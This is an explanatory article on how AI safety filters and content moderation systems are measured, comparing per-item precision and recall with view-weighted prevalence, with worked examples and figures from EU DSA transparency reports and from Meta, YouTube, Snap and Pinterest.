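# Prevalence and per-item accuracy as measures of AI safety filters

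## What a safety filter does and how its errors are counted

An AI safety filter is a classifier, working alone or with human reviewers, that blocks, removes or flags content judged to break a written policy. Social media companies run such filters on posts, images and videos. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators run filters on what users type and what the models produce. One common measure of a filter is per-item accuracy, the share of items, such as posts or prompts, that it classifies correctly. Another is prevalence, the share of all views that still go to rule-breaking items while the filter is running.

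Prevalence and per-item accuracy can rank two filters differently. One filter may make fewer mistakes, while the other leaves fewer people looking at rule-breaking posts. Deciding which is better requires knowing what each score counts, which depends on what happens to an item between when someone posts it and when someone else sees it.

### From posting to removal

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the UK communications regulator Ofcom wrote after two years of talks with six companies, describes in simplified form how platforms moderate a post. When a user posts an item, software compares it with databases of known rule-breaking material and blocks any copies. Anything else usually goes live within seconds, and a classifier scores it shortly before or after publication. The classifier is a model trained on examples that people have labelled, and its score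 is an estimate of how likely the item is to break a particular rule. Meta (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech.

A score has no effect until the company sets a threshold above which the system acts on the item, and there are often several thresholds. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that may remove an item when a violation is nearly certain and otherwise places it in a queue for human reviewers. To use invented numbers, the system might remove items that score above 0.98, queue those between 0.6 and 0.98, and leave the rest up unless a user reports them. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals are automatic, and many happen before anyone has seen the item. People still write the policies, train and check the models, and decide high-risk cases, as Meta's *Transforming content enforcement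 with AI* describes.

Items in the queue often stay visible while they wait, sometimes in a less prominent place. The queue never really empties, because below the highest-scoring items there is always a larger pool with somewhat lower scores that might also be worth reviewing. The company therefore has to decide what reviewers see first, and the order affects how many people see each item before it comes down. In Ofcom's example, one item is probably severe abuse and draws 100 views an hour. Another is only moderately harmful, and less certainly so, but it draws 10,000 views an hour and is still climbing. Facebook ranks items by the severity of the suspected harm, the likelihood of a violation and the speed at which the item is spreading.

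On a chatbot or an image generator, the item is a prompt or the model's output. The filter usually checks it before the user sees a result, and the audience is normally one person.

### Counting items

Every item ends up in one of four groups, depending on whether it broke the policy and whether the filter acted on it. "Positive" means only that the filter acted, and "negative" means only that it did not. The table below gives invented counts for a day on which users post 100,000 items to a service.

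| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| True positive: violating, and the filter acted | 700 |
| False negative: violating, and the filter did not act | 300 |
| False positive: permitted, and the filter acted | 100 |
| True negative: permitted, and the filter did not act | 98,900 |
| Total | 100,000 |

Four ratios come out of these counts.

- **Base rate** is the share of all items that are violating before the filter acts: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.
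- **Precision** is the share of the items the filter acted on that really were violating: 700 out of 800, or 87.5%.
- **Recall** is the share of the violating items that the filter acted on: 700 out of 1,000, or 70%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of the permitted items that the filter acted on by mistake: 100 out of 99,000, or about 0.1%.

Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the same 100 mistakes, but precision makes the filter look much worse. One removal in eight was wrong, while the filter removed only one permitted item in a thousand. The two figures differ because the base rate is low. There are so many permitted items that even a tiny error rate among them produces a noticeable share of the removals.

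The low base rate also makes plain accuracy, the share of items the filter judged correctly, misleading. The filter's accuracy here is 99.6%, but a filter that never acted would score 99%, because 99% of the items were permitted. Google's guide for developers advises against using plain accuracy for any task in which one class is rare, for the same reason. This is why people who speak of a filter's accuracy per item usually mean precision and recall.

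All these numbers depend on where the company sets the threshold. If the company raises it, the filter acts on fewer items, so false positives tend to fall and false negatives tend to rise. Lowering it has the opposite effect. A company can therefore raise recall without improving its classifier if it accepts more wrongful removals, so a recall figure is of little use without a precision figure.

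Error counts also depend on whether we count the human reviewers as part of the filter. Suppose the classifier sends a harmless joke to the queue and a reviewer clears it. That is a false positive for the classifier alone, but a true negative for the classifier and reviewer together. Both ways of counting are valid, but the precision figures they produce are not comparable. Filling in the table also requires someone, usually a trained reviewer, to decide which items actually broke the policy, and that person can be mistaken.

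### Counting views

So far every item has counted once, no matter how many people saw it. A view is one showing of an item to one person; some companies call this an "impression". Here is the same day on the same service, with the views each group of items received.

| Outcome | Items | Views |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 700 | 2,000 |
| False negative | 300 | 8,000 |
| False positive | 100 | 1,000 |
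| True negative | 98,900 | 9,989,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all views that went to violating items, which are the true positives and the false negatives. The true positives received 2,000 views and the false negatives received 8,000, for a total of 10,000 out of 10 million. Prevalence is therefore 0.1%, or 10 views in every 10,000.

The filter caught the items in the top row, but they still received 2,000 views because it caught some of them late. Facebook lists four reasons why people see violating content: it is detected after people have seen it, it stays up during review, a reviewer mistakenly leaves it up, or nobody detects it. A count of items treats late detection and slow review as successes because the item eventually came down. Prevalence includes the views from all four causes.

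Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, estimated how much engagement Facebook prevents by removing posts. They tracked about 2.6 million public posts by news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian in the summer of 2023 and recorded which ones disappeared. They also modelled how posts gather likes, shares and comments to estimate how much engagement each removed post would have drawn had it stayed up. Removal prevented only 24–30% of that predicted engagement, mostly because posts gather engagement quickly and removal came late. The median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025).

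The result is less damning than it sounds, partly because engagement is only a stand-in for views. The researchers also checked the English-language pages only once every six hours, so a post that Facebook blocked at upload could not have entered their data. Their estimate covers only removals that came late enough for an outsider to notice, which prevent the fewest views. For these items, a true positive in the first column can still mean that most of the likely audience had already seen the post.

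In statistics and machine learning, "prevalence" commonly means the base rate, which is the share of items that belong to the class being detected. In slides from a Stanford University machine-learning course, for example, precision equals prevalence at a threshold of zero, where the model flags everything. On social media platforms, "prevalence" means the share of views that go to such items. In the example above, the base rate is 1% and the prevalence is 0.1%, so confusing the two would produce a tenfold error.

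### Viral items and the long tail

The views column adds more than timing because audiences vary greatly in size. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, drew random samples of public YouTube videos. Among those in English, the median video had 38 views and the mean was about 7,600. Nearly two-thirds had 100 views or fewer. The most-viewed 1% received 85% of all views, and the top 0.1% alone received 54%. The least-viewed 90% shared less than 2%. The true concentration is probably higher, since a random sample of about 34,000 videos is likely to miss the site's few biggest hits.

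Other platforms show a similar pattern. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, collected almost every post still available from one hour in April 2024, more than five million in total. The most common view count was around 100, but a few very popular posts raised the mean to 2,533. On the Facebook pages that Edelson and colleagues studied, the top 1% of English-language posts drew 58% of the engagement. *SILC* (2026), a paper on video delivery, found less skew in 2.65 million TikTok videos, where 20% of the videos received 80% of the views. But its sample came from data donated by users, which probably include few of the videos that hardly anyone watches.

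Part of the cause is the recommendation system, the software that picks what to show each user next. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) gives a commercial explanation. When a thousand videos suit a viewer equally well and five already have millions of views, those five are the safer choice for a company that sells advertising, so popular videos become more popular. Recommendations drive almost three-quarters of YouTube's traffic. The other part of the cause is that many uploaders are not looking for an audience. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) mentions homework assignments and recorded Zoom meetings among the videos its researchers found. About 5% of the videos in that sample had no views.

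An item is viral when it gets a very large number of views in a short time. The long tail is the mass of items that each get few views. If items are graphed from most to least popular, the curve drops steeply and then forms a long tail close to zero. On most platforms, the tail holds nearly all the items but only a small share of the views.

Suppose that one of the 300 false negatives in the worked example went viral and accounts for 6,000 of their 8,000 views. Had the filter caught that item before anyone saw it, recall would have risen only from 70% to 70.1%, while prevalence would have fallen from 0.1% to 0.04%. Because a single item can affect the two measures so differently, two filters could rank one way on recall and the other way on prevalence.

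### What "violating" leaves out

Both tables sort items by whether they are violating, which means that they break the written policy in force on the service, not that they are harmful. Ofcom points out that companies ban some things that do little or no harm, such as spam, which may merely annoy people, and permit some things that many people consider harmful. Misinformation and conspiracy theories, for instance, often break no rule unless they also fall under another ban, such as one on racial hatred. Some services make such content harder to find without removing it, but it is still permitted, so its views do not add to prevalence, and a filter that leaves it up has made no mistake.

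A policy change can therefore change both scores without any change to the filter or to what users see. Suppose that 100 of the 300 false negatives, with 3,000 views in total, broke only a rule against one kind of insult, and that the filter had never caught a post of that kind. If the company repeals the rule, those 100 items become true negatives. Recall rises from 70% to 78%, and prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.07%.

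## Per-item accuracy: precision, recall and the items they are computed on

Every per-item score is an average over a set of items. The set may be everything users posted last month, a sample of what the filter removed, or a few thousand examples that a company's policy experts picked by hand. Testing the same filter on a different set can change its score far more than improving the classifier would.

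### One filter on two sets of items

Suppose a filter has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its developer tests it on 1,000 items, half of them violating. The filter catches 495 of the 500 violating items and wrongly flags 5 of the 500 permitted ones, so precision, recall and overall accuracy are all 99%.

A company then runs the filter on a service where one post in 10,000 is violating. A million posts include 100 violating ones, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 permitted posts, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged posts are violating, so the filter's precision is about 1%, even though its plain accuracy is still 99%.

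The filter is equally good at its job in both places, and only the base rate has changed. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With recall fixed at 99% and the false positive rate at 1%, precision falls with the base rate as follows.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
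| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

A company could still use this filter to fill a review queue, but its reviewers would have to clear about 100 permitted items for each violating one they found. To remove items automatically with 90% precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 91,000. A test set with 500 permitted items is far too small to check that, because a filter that wrongly flags one permitted item in 1,000 would probably flag none of the 500. Its precision on the live service would be about 9%.

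Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the base rate, but they do depend on which items are in the test set. A nudity filter will rarely flag a photograph of a bridge and will more often flag one of a woman breastfeeding. If the permitted half of the test set consists of bridges, the false positive rate will be very low. Recall is likewise higher on copies of old material than on newly invented insults.

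### F1 and the precision-recall curve

F1 combines precision and recall into a single number. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with 100% precision and 2% recall has an F1 of about 4%, while the ordinary average of the two scores is 51%.

F1 is more informative than plain accuracy, as a deliberately crude filter in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) shows. The filter removed comments that contained certain keywords from a collection of about 1.7 million news-site comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but removing nothing would have been about 94% accurate. Its precision was 58% and its recall was 33%, which gives an F1 of about 42%.

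As Wei and colleagues point out, someone who sees only a platform's F1 cannot tell whether it removes too much or too little. A filter with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but the first misses many items it should remove and the second removes many it should not. F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision does. The filter in the table above has an F1 of 99% on the balanced test set and about 2% on the live service.

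F1 describes a filter at one threshold. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers draw a precision-recall curve. They rank the test items from the highest score to the lowest, lower the threshold one item at a time, and plot precision against recall at each step. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The area is 1 for a perfect classifier, which ranks every violating item above every permitted one, and about equal to the base rate for a classifier that assigns scores at random.

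Suppose a classifier ranks ten items, four of them violating, and places the violating ones first, second, fourth and seventh. As the threshold reaches each of the four, precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7. The average of these, 0.83, is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. If ten items with similar scores replace each permitted item, as would happen on a service with a lower base rate, the four precisions become 1/1, 2/2, 3/13 and 4/34. The area falls to 0.59, even though the classifier separates violating items from permitted ones as well as before. Two areas, like two F1 scores, are therefore comparable only if they come from the same test set, or at least from sets with the same mix of violating and permitted items.

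### A test set that experts built

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how one company builds such a set. Pinterest's policy specialists label each item, and their labels count as the truth. Software finds new candidates by looking for images unlike those already in the set, so that the specialists spend their time on unfamiliar cases. When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the existing items under the new rules.

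The set for adult content has a balanced mix of violating and permitted images. Pinterest also includes a higher share of rare content and borderline cases than its users normally post. This suits the set's purpose, which is to find where a reviewer or a model misapplies the policy. A random sample of posts would contain few violating images and few hard ones, so the specialists would spend most of their time labelling easy images.

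Pinterest used the set to compare human reviewers with language models from 2024 and 2025. The results below are percentage-point differences from the score of a single non-specialist reviewer.

| Who or what judged the images | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three reviewers | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5, prompt tuned for balance | −8.2 | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 |
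| GPT-5, prompt tuned for few false positives | −1.0 | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt tuned for balance | −19.8 | +22.5 | +47.7 | −0.5 |

GPT-5 with the balanced prompt had almost the same F1 as the three reviewers, but it wrongly flagged about 19 more of every 100 permitted images than they did. Its higher recall made up for those mistakes because half the images in the set were violating, but it would not do so on a live service, where nearly every image is permitted. The difference was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F1 was within a point of the single reviewer's while its false positive rate was 48 points higher.

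Those false positive rates would be lower on ordinary posts, because the permitted images in the set are unusually hard to classify. Pinterest also does not rely on any one of these models alone in production. Readers can use the table to rank the judges on difficult images, but not to determine what share of Pinterest's removals are correct.

The two GPT-5 rows also show that rewording a prompt can have the same effect as changing a threshold. Rewriting the instructions for the same model moved recall by almost 24 points.

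### Why recall costs more to measure than precision

A company has to sample live content to learhow a filter performs on it. Precision is easy to estimate this way because the company already knows which items the filter removed. It draws a few hundred of them at random and has reviewers judge whether each one violated policy. If precision is about 90%, 400 labels are enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

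Recall also depends on the violating items that the filter missed, which are scattered among everything the company left up. If one in 1,000 of the remaining items is violating, a random sample of 400 will probably contain none. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes 95,941 labels. Getting within 5% takes about 1.5 million. The number of labels needed grows as violations become rarer. By the same formula, estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% would take about 960,000.

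Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed. The company first runs a second classifier over the items it left up and sorts them into bins by score. Reviewers label a small pilot sample from each bin. Bins with almost no violating items need few further labels, so reviewers can spend most of their effort on bins where the result is uncertain. The company then weights each bin's result by the number of items in it. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because reviewers still supply every label used in the estimate. In simulations on the news comments, the best version of the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

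Wei and colleagues tried the method on December 2022 comments from six Reddit communities, with savings of 15% to 42%. Estimated recall, the share of personal attacks that had been taken down, ranged from about 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These recall figures are upper limits because the researchers could not read the removed comments and had to assume that every one was a personal attack. The legal advice forum's moderators remove many comments for being off topic, so its true recall may be much lower.

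Platforms already collect counts of removals and appeals, but these are weak evidence of a filter's accuracy, as Davy shows in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Recall is harder to measure. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of this content, the filter might have improved, or it might have started removing permitted pictures. The number of appeals stayed level while the number of successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals rose. But many people whose posts are removed never appeal, and some groups appeal more readily than others, so these figures aren't enough to calculate precision.

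### What "accuracy" means in EU law

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The Act does not define accuracy, so a company could have met this requirement with a figure like the keyword filter's 95%. Davy calls the accuracy figures in platforms' early reports "essentially meaningless".

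Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. They draw partly on another law, the EU's AI Act, which also requires "accuracy" without naming a metric. A footnote in the expert guidelines that inspired the Act says that accuracy may not be the best metric for every application, and lists F1, false positives and false negatives as alternatives.

Their main argument starts from the rights that the Digital Services Act has to balance. Wrongly removing a post interferes with someone's freedom of expression, while missing hate speech leaves the people it targets without their legal protection against discrimination. If a platform publishes precision and recall separately, a regulator can see how it trades one kind of mistake for the other. Companies also have a right to conduct their business, so a duty to measure recall is proportionate only if the measurement is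 affordable. Stratified sampling is meant to make it affordable.

The metrics don't fit the rights perfectly, because a person deciding whether to post something has more reason to care about the false positive rate than about precision. Still, the argument against plain accuracy is strong.

The European Commission mostly adopted this reading. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set out a common template for the reports, with separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall. An earlier draft had included only an accuracy rate and an error rate. The regulation's annex lists all three metrics, although Davy maintains that the regulation left the choice of metrics untouched. Under the same annex, companies must also describe how much illegal or rule-breaking content people are exposed to, for example as a percentage of all views.

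The template asks for the three metrics "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this would make recall 100% for every platform, because a set of removed items contains no misses, and accuracy would equal precision. Companies therefore had to choose a wider set of items themselves. Wei and colleagues had already suggested using either all the content visible on the service or only the content that users had reported as illegal. The same filter could have very different recall on each.

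### What platforms reported in 2026

The first reports on the new template covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the reports of eight large platforms. The companies reported the first three columns of figures below, and the last column is calculated from them. If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of items, they determine what share of that set was violating.

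| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
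| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

In TikTok's row, for example, a precision of 97.6% implies about 25 wrongful removals for every 1,000 violating items that the filter caught, and a recall of 93.8% implies about 66 misses. Together these are 91 mistakes. With an accuracy of 91.8%, mistakes are 8.2% of the set, so the set has about 1,106 items. Only about 15 of those are permitted items that the filter correctly left alone.

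It is not credible that 96% of TikTok posts break its rules, so the set cannot be a random sample of them. The company may have used items that its systems or users had already flagged as suspicious. The calculation would then leave out violations that no one noticed, and recall would look high. Facebook's figures fit a set in which nearly everything is permitted, as in a sample of ordinary posts. Its recall of 52% may be lower than TikTok's only because the items it checked included more missed violations, so the figure does not show that Facebook catches a smaller share of violations.

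Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all come from the same set of items. Its precision and recall imply about 117 mistakes for every 1,000 correct removals. Even if the filter had correctly left no items up, its accuracy would be about 90%, but the report gives 84%. The company may have averaged several classifiers or used different sets for different metrics. If other companies did the same, the implied shares in their rows are only rough.

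YouTube's figures for user content are the oddest. They imply that its filter caught only 15 of every 10,000 violating items, which would make it close to useless, while its filter for ads supposedly misses almost nothing. The gap probably has more to do with what YouTube counted as a miss than with the quality of its classifiers. The problem doesn't show in the reported accuracy of 98.9%, because only about 1% of the items were violating and a filter that flagged nothing would have scored the same.

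Even if platforms sampled content the same way, their accuracy figures would not be fully comparable. Maynard notes in *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View* that the template fixes the names of the content categories but not what belongs in them. Each company judges its filter against its own policy, so a platform with a narrow rule on hate speech has an easier task than one with a broad rule. The law also requires a breakdown by language, but according to Trujillo and colleagues, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

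*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the Commission's announcement of the reports, gives the volume of moderation decisions as its example of what people can now easily compare. Even those volumes need careful interpretation. LinkedIn reported about 4 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service but entered only about 150,000 of them in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, although the two totals should in principle match. The new figures are most useful for following one platform over time, provided that it keeps its method and policies the same.

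### Meta's enforcement precision

In 2019, outside experts hired by Facebook to review its transparency reports urged the company to publish precision and recall. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although it already used them internally. Meta finally published a worldwide estimate of precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The company calls this measure enforcement precision and defines it as the share of its removals that were correct. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

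In the same announcement, Meta said that it removed less than 1% of everything people produced on the two services in that quarter, and that its mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of everything produced. The same counts can give both an error rate of one in ten and an error rate of one in 1,000. Suppose that users publish 1,000 posts and Meta removes 10 of them, one wrongly. Nine of the 10 removals were correct, so precision is 90%, and the one mistaken removal is 0.1% of all posts.

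The 90% is a share of removed posts, while the 0.1% is a share of all posts. The 90% is more relevant to someone whose post Meta has just removed, because it is the chance that the removal was correct. The 0.1% is more relevant to someone about to publish a post, because it is close to the false positive rate when nearly all posts are permitted. Meta's users produced hundreds of billions of items in the quarter. If they produced 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million mistaken removals. The true number may be lower, since Meta gave only an upper limit.

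The error rate held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram removals that were wrongful had therefore fallen from roughly one in eight to one in twelve. Better classifiers could explain the drop, but so could a decision to act only on clearer cases, and Meta had been cutting back its automated enforcement since January 2025.

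Enforcement precision can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because it leaves out the posts that stayed up. In the example with 1,000 posts, precision is 90% no matter how many of the 990 posts Meta left up were violating. If one of them was violating, the filter caught 9 of 10 violating posts, and recall is 90%. If 30 of them were violating, it caught 9 of 39, and recall is 23%.

Meta's reports also show how much a precision figure depends on the items it is computed on. Meta told the EU that its automated systems had a precision of 96% on Facebook and 97% on Instagram in the second half of 2025. Its worldwide figures for enforcement precision in the third quarter of that year implied that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both sets of figures may well be right, because the EU figures cover only automated moderation, while enforcement precision covers all removals.

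## Prevalence: the share of views that go to violating content

Enforcement precision covers only the posts that Meta took down. Prevalence covers everything people saw, and its formula is:

prevalence = views of violating items ÷ all views

Companies estimate the figure by having reviewers label a sample of views, so it is subject to both sampling error and reviewers' mistakes.

### Why companies chose to count views

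Facebook began publishing enforcement reports in May 2018. In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Plumb, then the company's head of product policy research, writes that the first two editions contained three metrics: the number of items the company acted on, the share of those items it found before any user reported them (the proactive rate), and prevalence.

Facebook argued in 2019 that prevalence was critical because online content does harm by being seen, and some posts go viral while others sit unseen for years. It compared prevalence to an air-quality reading, which gives the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

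The other two metrics are poor measures of what people see. Facebook (2021) reported that its proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but still called prevalence its most important metric. If the company removes 100 posts and found 97 of them itself, the proactive rate is 97% whether 10 or 10,000 violating posts are still up.

YouTube similarly argued against relying on the time it takes to remove a video. A violating video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views does less damage than one that gets thousands of views in the few hours before its removal.

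### What YouTube and Snap report

YouTube has tracked its violative view rate since 2017 and first published it in 2021. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put it at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, or 16 to 18 views per 10,000. Wakabayashi reported that it had been 0.63–0.72% three years earlier. YouTube credited the fall largely to its investment in machine learning. The rate then levelled off. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) lists values between 0.17% and 0.20% for every quarter from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021, when the rate was 0.18%.

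The 2017 and 2020 figures are not strictly comparable. According to YouTube's FAQ, the rate covered only the last 28 days of each quarter until early 2019 and now covers the whole quarter. That change is unlikely to explain a fall of about three-quarters. Changes to the rules also move the rate. YouTube warns on its *Views* page, which defines the metric, that the rate will rise if the company bans a new type of content. In early 2025, stricter rules on online gambling caused a slight increase, according to YouTube's log of changes to its reports.

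The violative view rate also depends on what counts as a view. A view is one person watching a video for any length of time, even if the person leaves before the objectionable part. On August 24, 2026, YouTube changed how it counts the public views on its videos and said that many creators might see higher numbers (Combs, 2026, *YouTube to change how it counts video views*). A similar change to how it counted views of short videos in 2025 did not affect the violative view rate. A looser definition would leave the rate unchanged if violating and permitted videos gained views in the same proportion, but counting very brief views would raise it if people tend to click away from violating videos within a second or two.

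Snapchat's rate is much lower. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives about 0.01% for the second half of 2025, or one in every 10,000 views of Snaps and Stories, the photos and videos that people share on the app. Sexual content made up the largest part, at 0.005%. The headline figure was also 0.01% in Snap's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 and in the one for the first half of 2025. The true rate could have as much as tripled over that time, because anything between 0.005% and 0.015% rounds to 0.01%. The latest figures for individual policies add up to 0.014%.

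Snap reports a rate of 0.0003% for what it calls severe harms but 0.00105% for child sexual exploitation and abuse alone. Either Snap does not treat everything in that category as severe, or the two figures are inconsistent.

Snap and YouTube measure these rates differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that Snapchat is many times cleaner. Each company applies its own rules, and YouTube leaves out spam and livestreams, while Snap includes spam. A glance at a photo also counts as one view, the same as an hour-long video.

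### What Meta reports

Meta publishes prevalence separately for each policy on each service. For Facebook in the last quarter of 2021, Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* gives 0.11–0.12% for bullying and harassment, 0.03% for adult nudity and sexual activity, and 0.02–0.03% for hate speech. For rare violations such as terrorist propaganda and drug sales, Meta gave only an upper limit of 0.05%, and it published no figure for child sexual exploitation.

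In the first half of 2026, Meta reported that prevalence had stayed about the same in most areas, with two exceptions. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited large language models, which it had deployed to close gaps in its enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points, to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, an increase of about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram. Meta attributed this increase to world events.

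Over a longer period, the same Facebook figure has changed for many different reasons. The explanations below are Meta's own, including those in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The 2024 value comes from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Reasons Meta gave for changes since the previous row |
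|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 0.03–0.04% | |
| Late 2024 | about 0.06% | Better-trained reviewers labelled samples more accurately |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes to reduce wrongful removals; further reviewer training |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | World events |

The figure rose nearly sixfold in less than five years. Part of that rise was a change in measurement only, because better-trained reviewers recognised violations that earlier reviewers would have missed. Meta has not said how much of the rise this explains.

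The fall in nudity may also have more than one cause. In March 2026, Meta said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The language models may well have reduced how much nudity people saw, but Meta was also changing how it measured prevalence over the same months.

### Three factors behind the number

A city's air can get worse because there is more traffic or less wind, even if every car has a better exhaust filter. Prevalence likewise depends on how much violating content users post and how widely the service spreads it, as well as on the safety filter. The prevalence that remains while the filter is running, or residual prevalence, is the product of three factors:

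residual prevalence = base rate × relative reach × share of views not prevented

- **Base rate**, as before, is the share of items that are violating. It depends on what users post.
- **Relative reach** is the average number of views a violating item would get without the filter, divided by the average number of views per item on the service. It depends mostly on the ranking system and on what people choose to watch and share.
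- **Share of views not prevented** is the share of those expected views that happen despite the filter. It equals 1 minus view-weighted recall, which is the share of the expected views that the filter prevents.

In the first section's example, the base rate was 1%, with 1,000 violating items, and the average item got 100 views. Suppose the violating items would have drawn 40,000 views without a filter, or 40 each. Their relative reach is then 0.4. They received 10,000 views, so the filter failed to prevent 25% of those views. Prevalence is therefore 1% × 0.4 × 25% = 0.1%, the same as before.

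The next table changes these factors while holding the service's total views at 10 million.

| What changes | Base rate | Relative reach | Views not prevented | Residual prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.4 | 25% | 0.10% |
| Users post twice as much violating content | 2% | 0.4 | 25% | 0.20% |
| The ranking system shows violating items half as often | 1% | 0.2 | 25% | 0.05% |
| The filter misses half as many views | 1% | 0.4 | 12.5% | 0.05% |
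| Users post twice as much, and the filter misses half as many views | 2% | 0.4 | 12.5% | 0.10% |

A change in ranking can halve prevalence, just as a much better filter can. In the last row, the filter has improved greatly but prevalence has not changed.

Prevalence can also be low when the filter is weak. If violating items had a relative reach of 0.1, a filter that prevented 5% of their views would still leave prevalence slightly below 0.1%. According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, Facebook cited its low prevalence figures in disputing a leaked internal estimate that it acted on only 3–5% of hate speech. The prevalence figures and the leaked estimate could both have been right.

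The factors affect one another. Banning persistent offenders lowers a company's future base rate, and feeding classifier scores into its ranking system lowers relative reach. Facebook counts reduced distribution among the efforts that prevalence is meant to capture. Faster spread also makes filtering harder, because a post can reach more of its audience before a reviewer opens it.

Meta's explanation for the rise in violent content fits this account. A war or an attack captured on video gives people more violent footage to post and may draw more viewers to each clip, so prevalence can rise even if the filter works as well as before. Prevalence rose by the same amount on Facebook and Instagram, which is some evidence for a cause outside either filter. This evidence is not conclusive, because Meta applies the same rules to both services, and a change in how it enforced them could have affected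 both.

### How to isolate the filter's effect

Companies often treat prevalence as a measure of their own performance. In a risk assessment for the European Commission, Google (2024) lists the violative view rate under the heading "Measuring Success". Lower exposure is good for viewers whatever its cause. But to find out how much of a fall in prevalence the filter caused, a company needs to know what prevalence would have been without the filter, or with an older version.

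A randomised holdout is the best way to measure how a new filter affects prevalence. The company keeps a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old filter while everyone else gets the new one. Both groups use the service at the same time, with the same ranking system and the same incoming posts, so any difference in prevalence between them should come from the filter or from chance.

Suppose prevalence is 0.15% before the launch. A month later, during a war, it is 0.20% among holdout users, who still have the old filter, and 0.15% among users with the new one. The difference shows that the new filter prevented a quarter of the violating views that the old one would have let through. The published figure would barely change, so an observer who saw only that figure might conclude that the new filter had achieved nothing.

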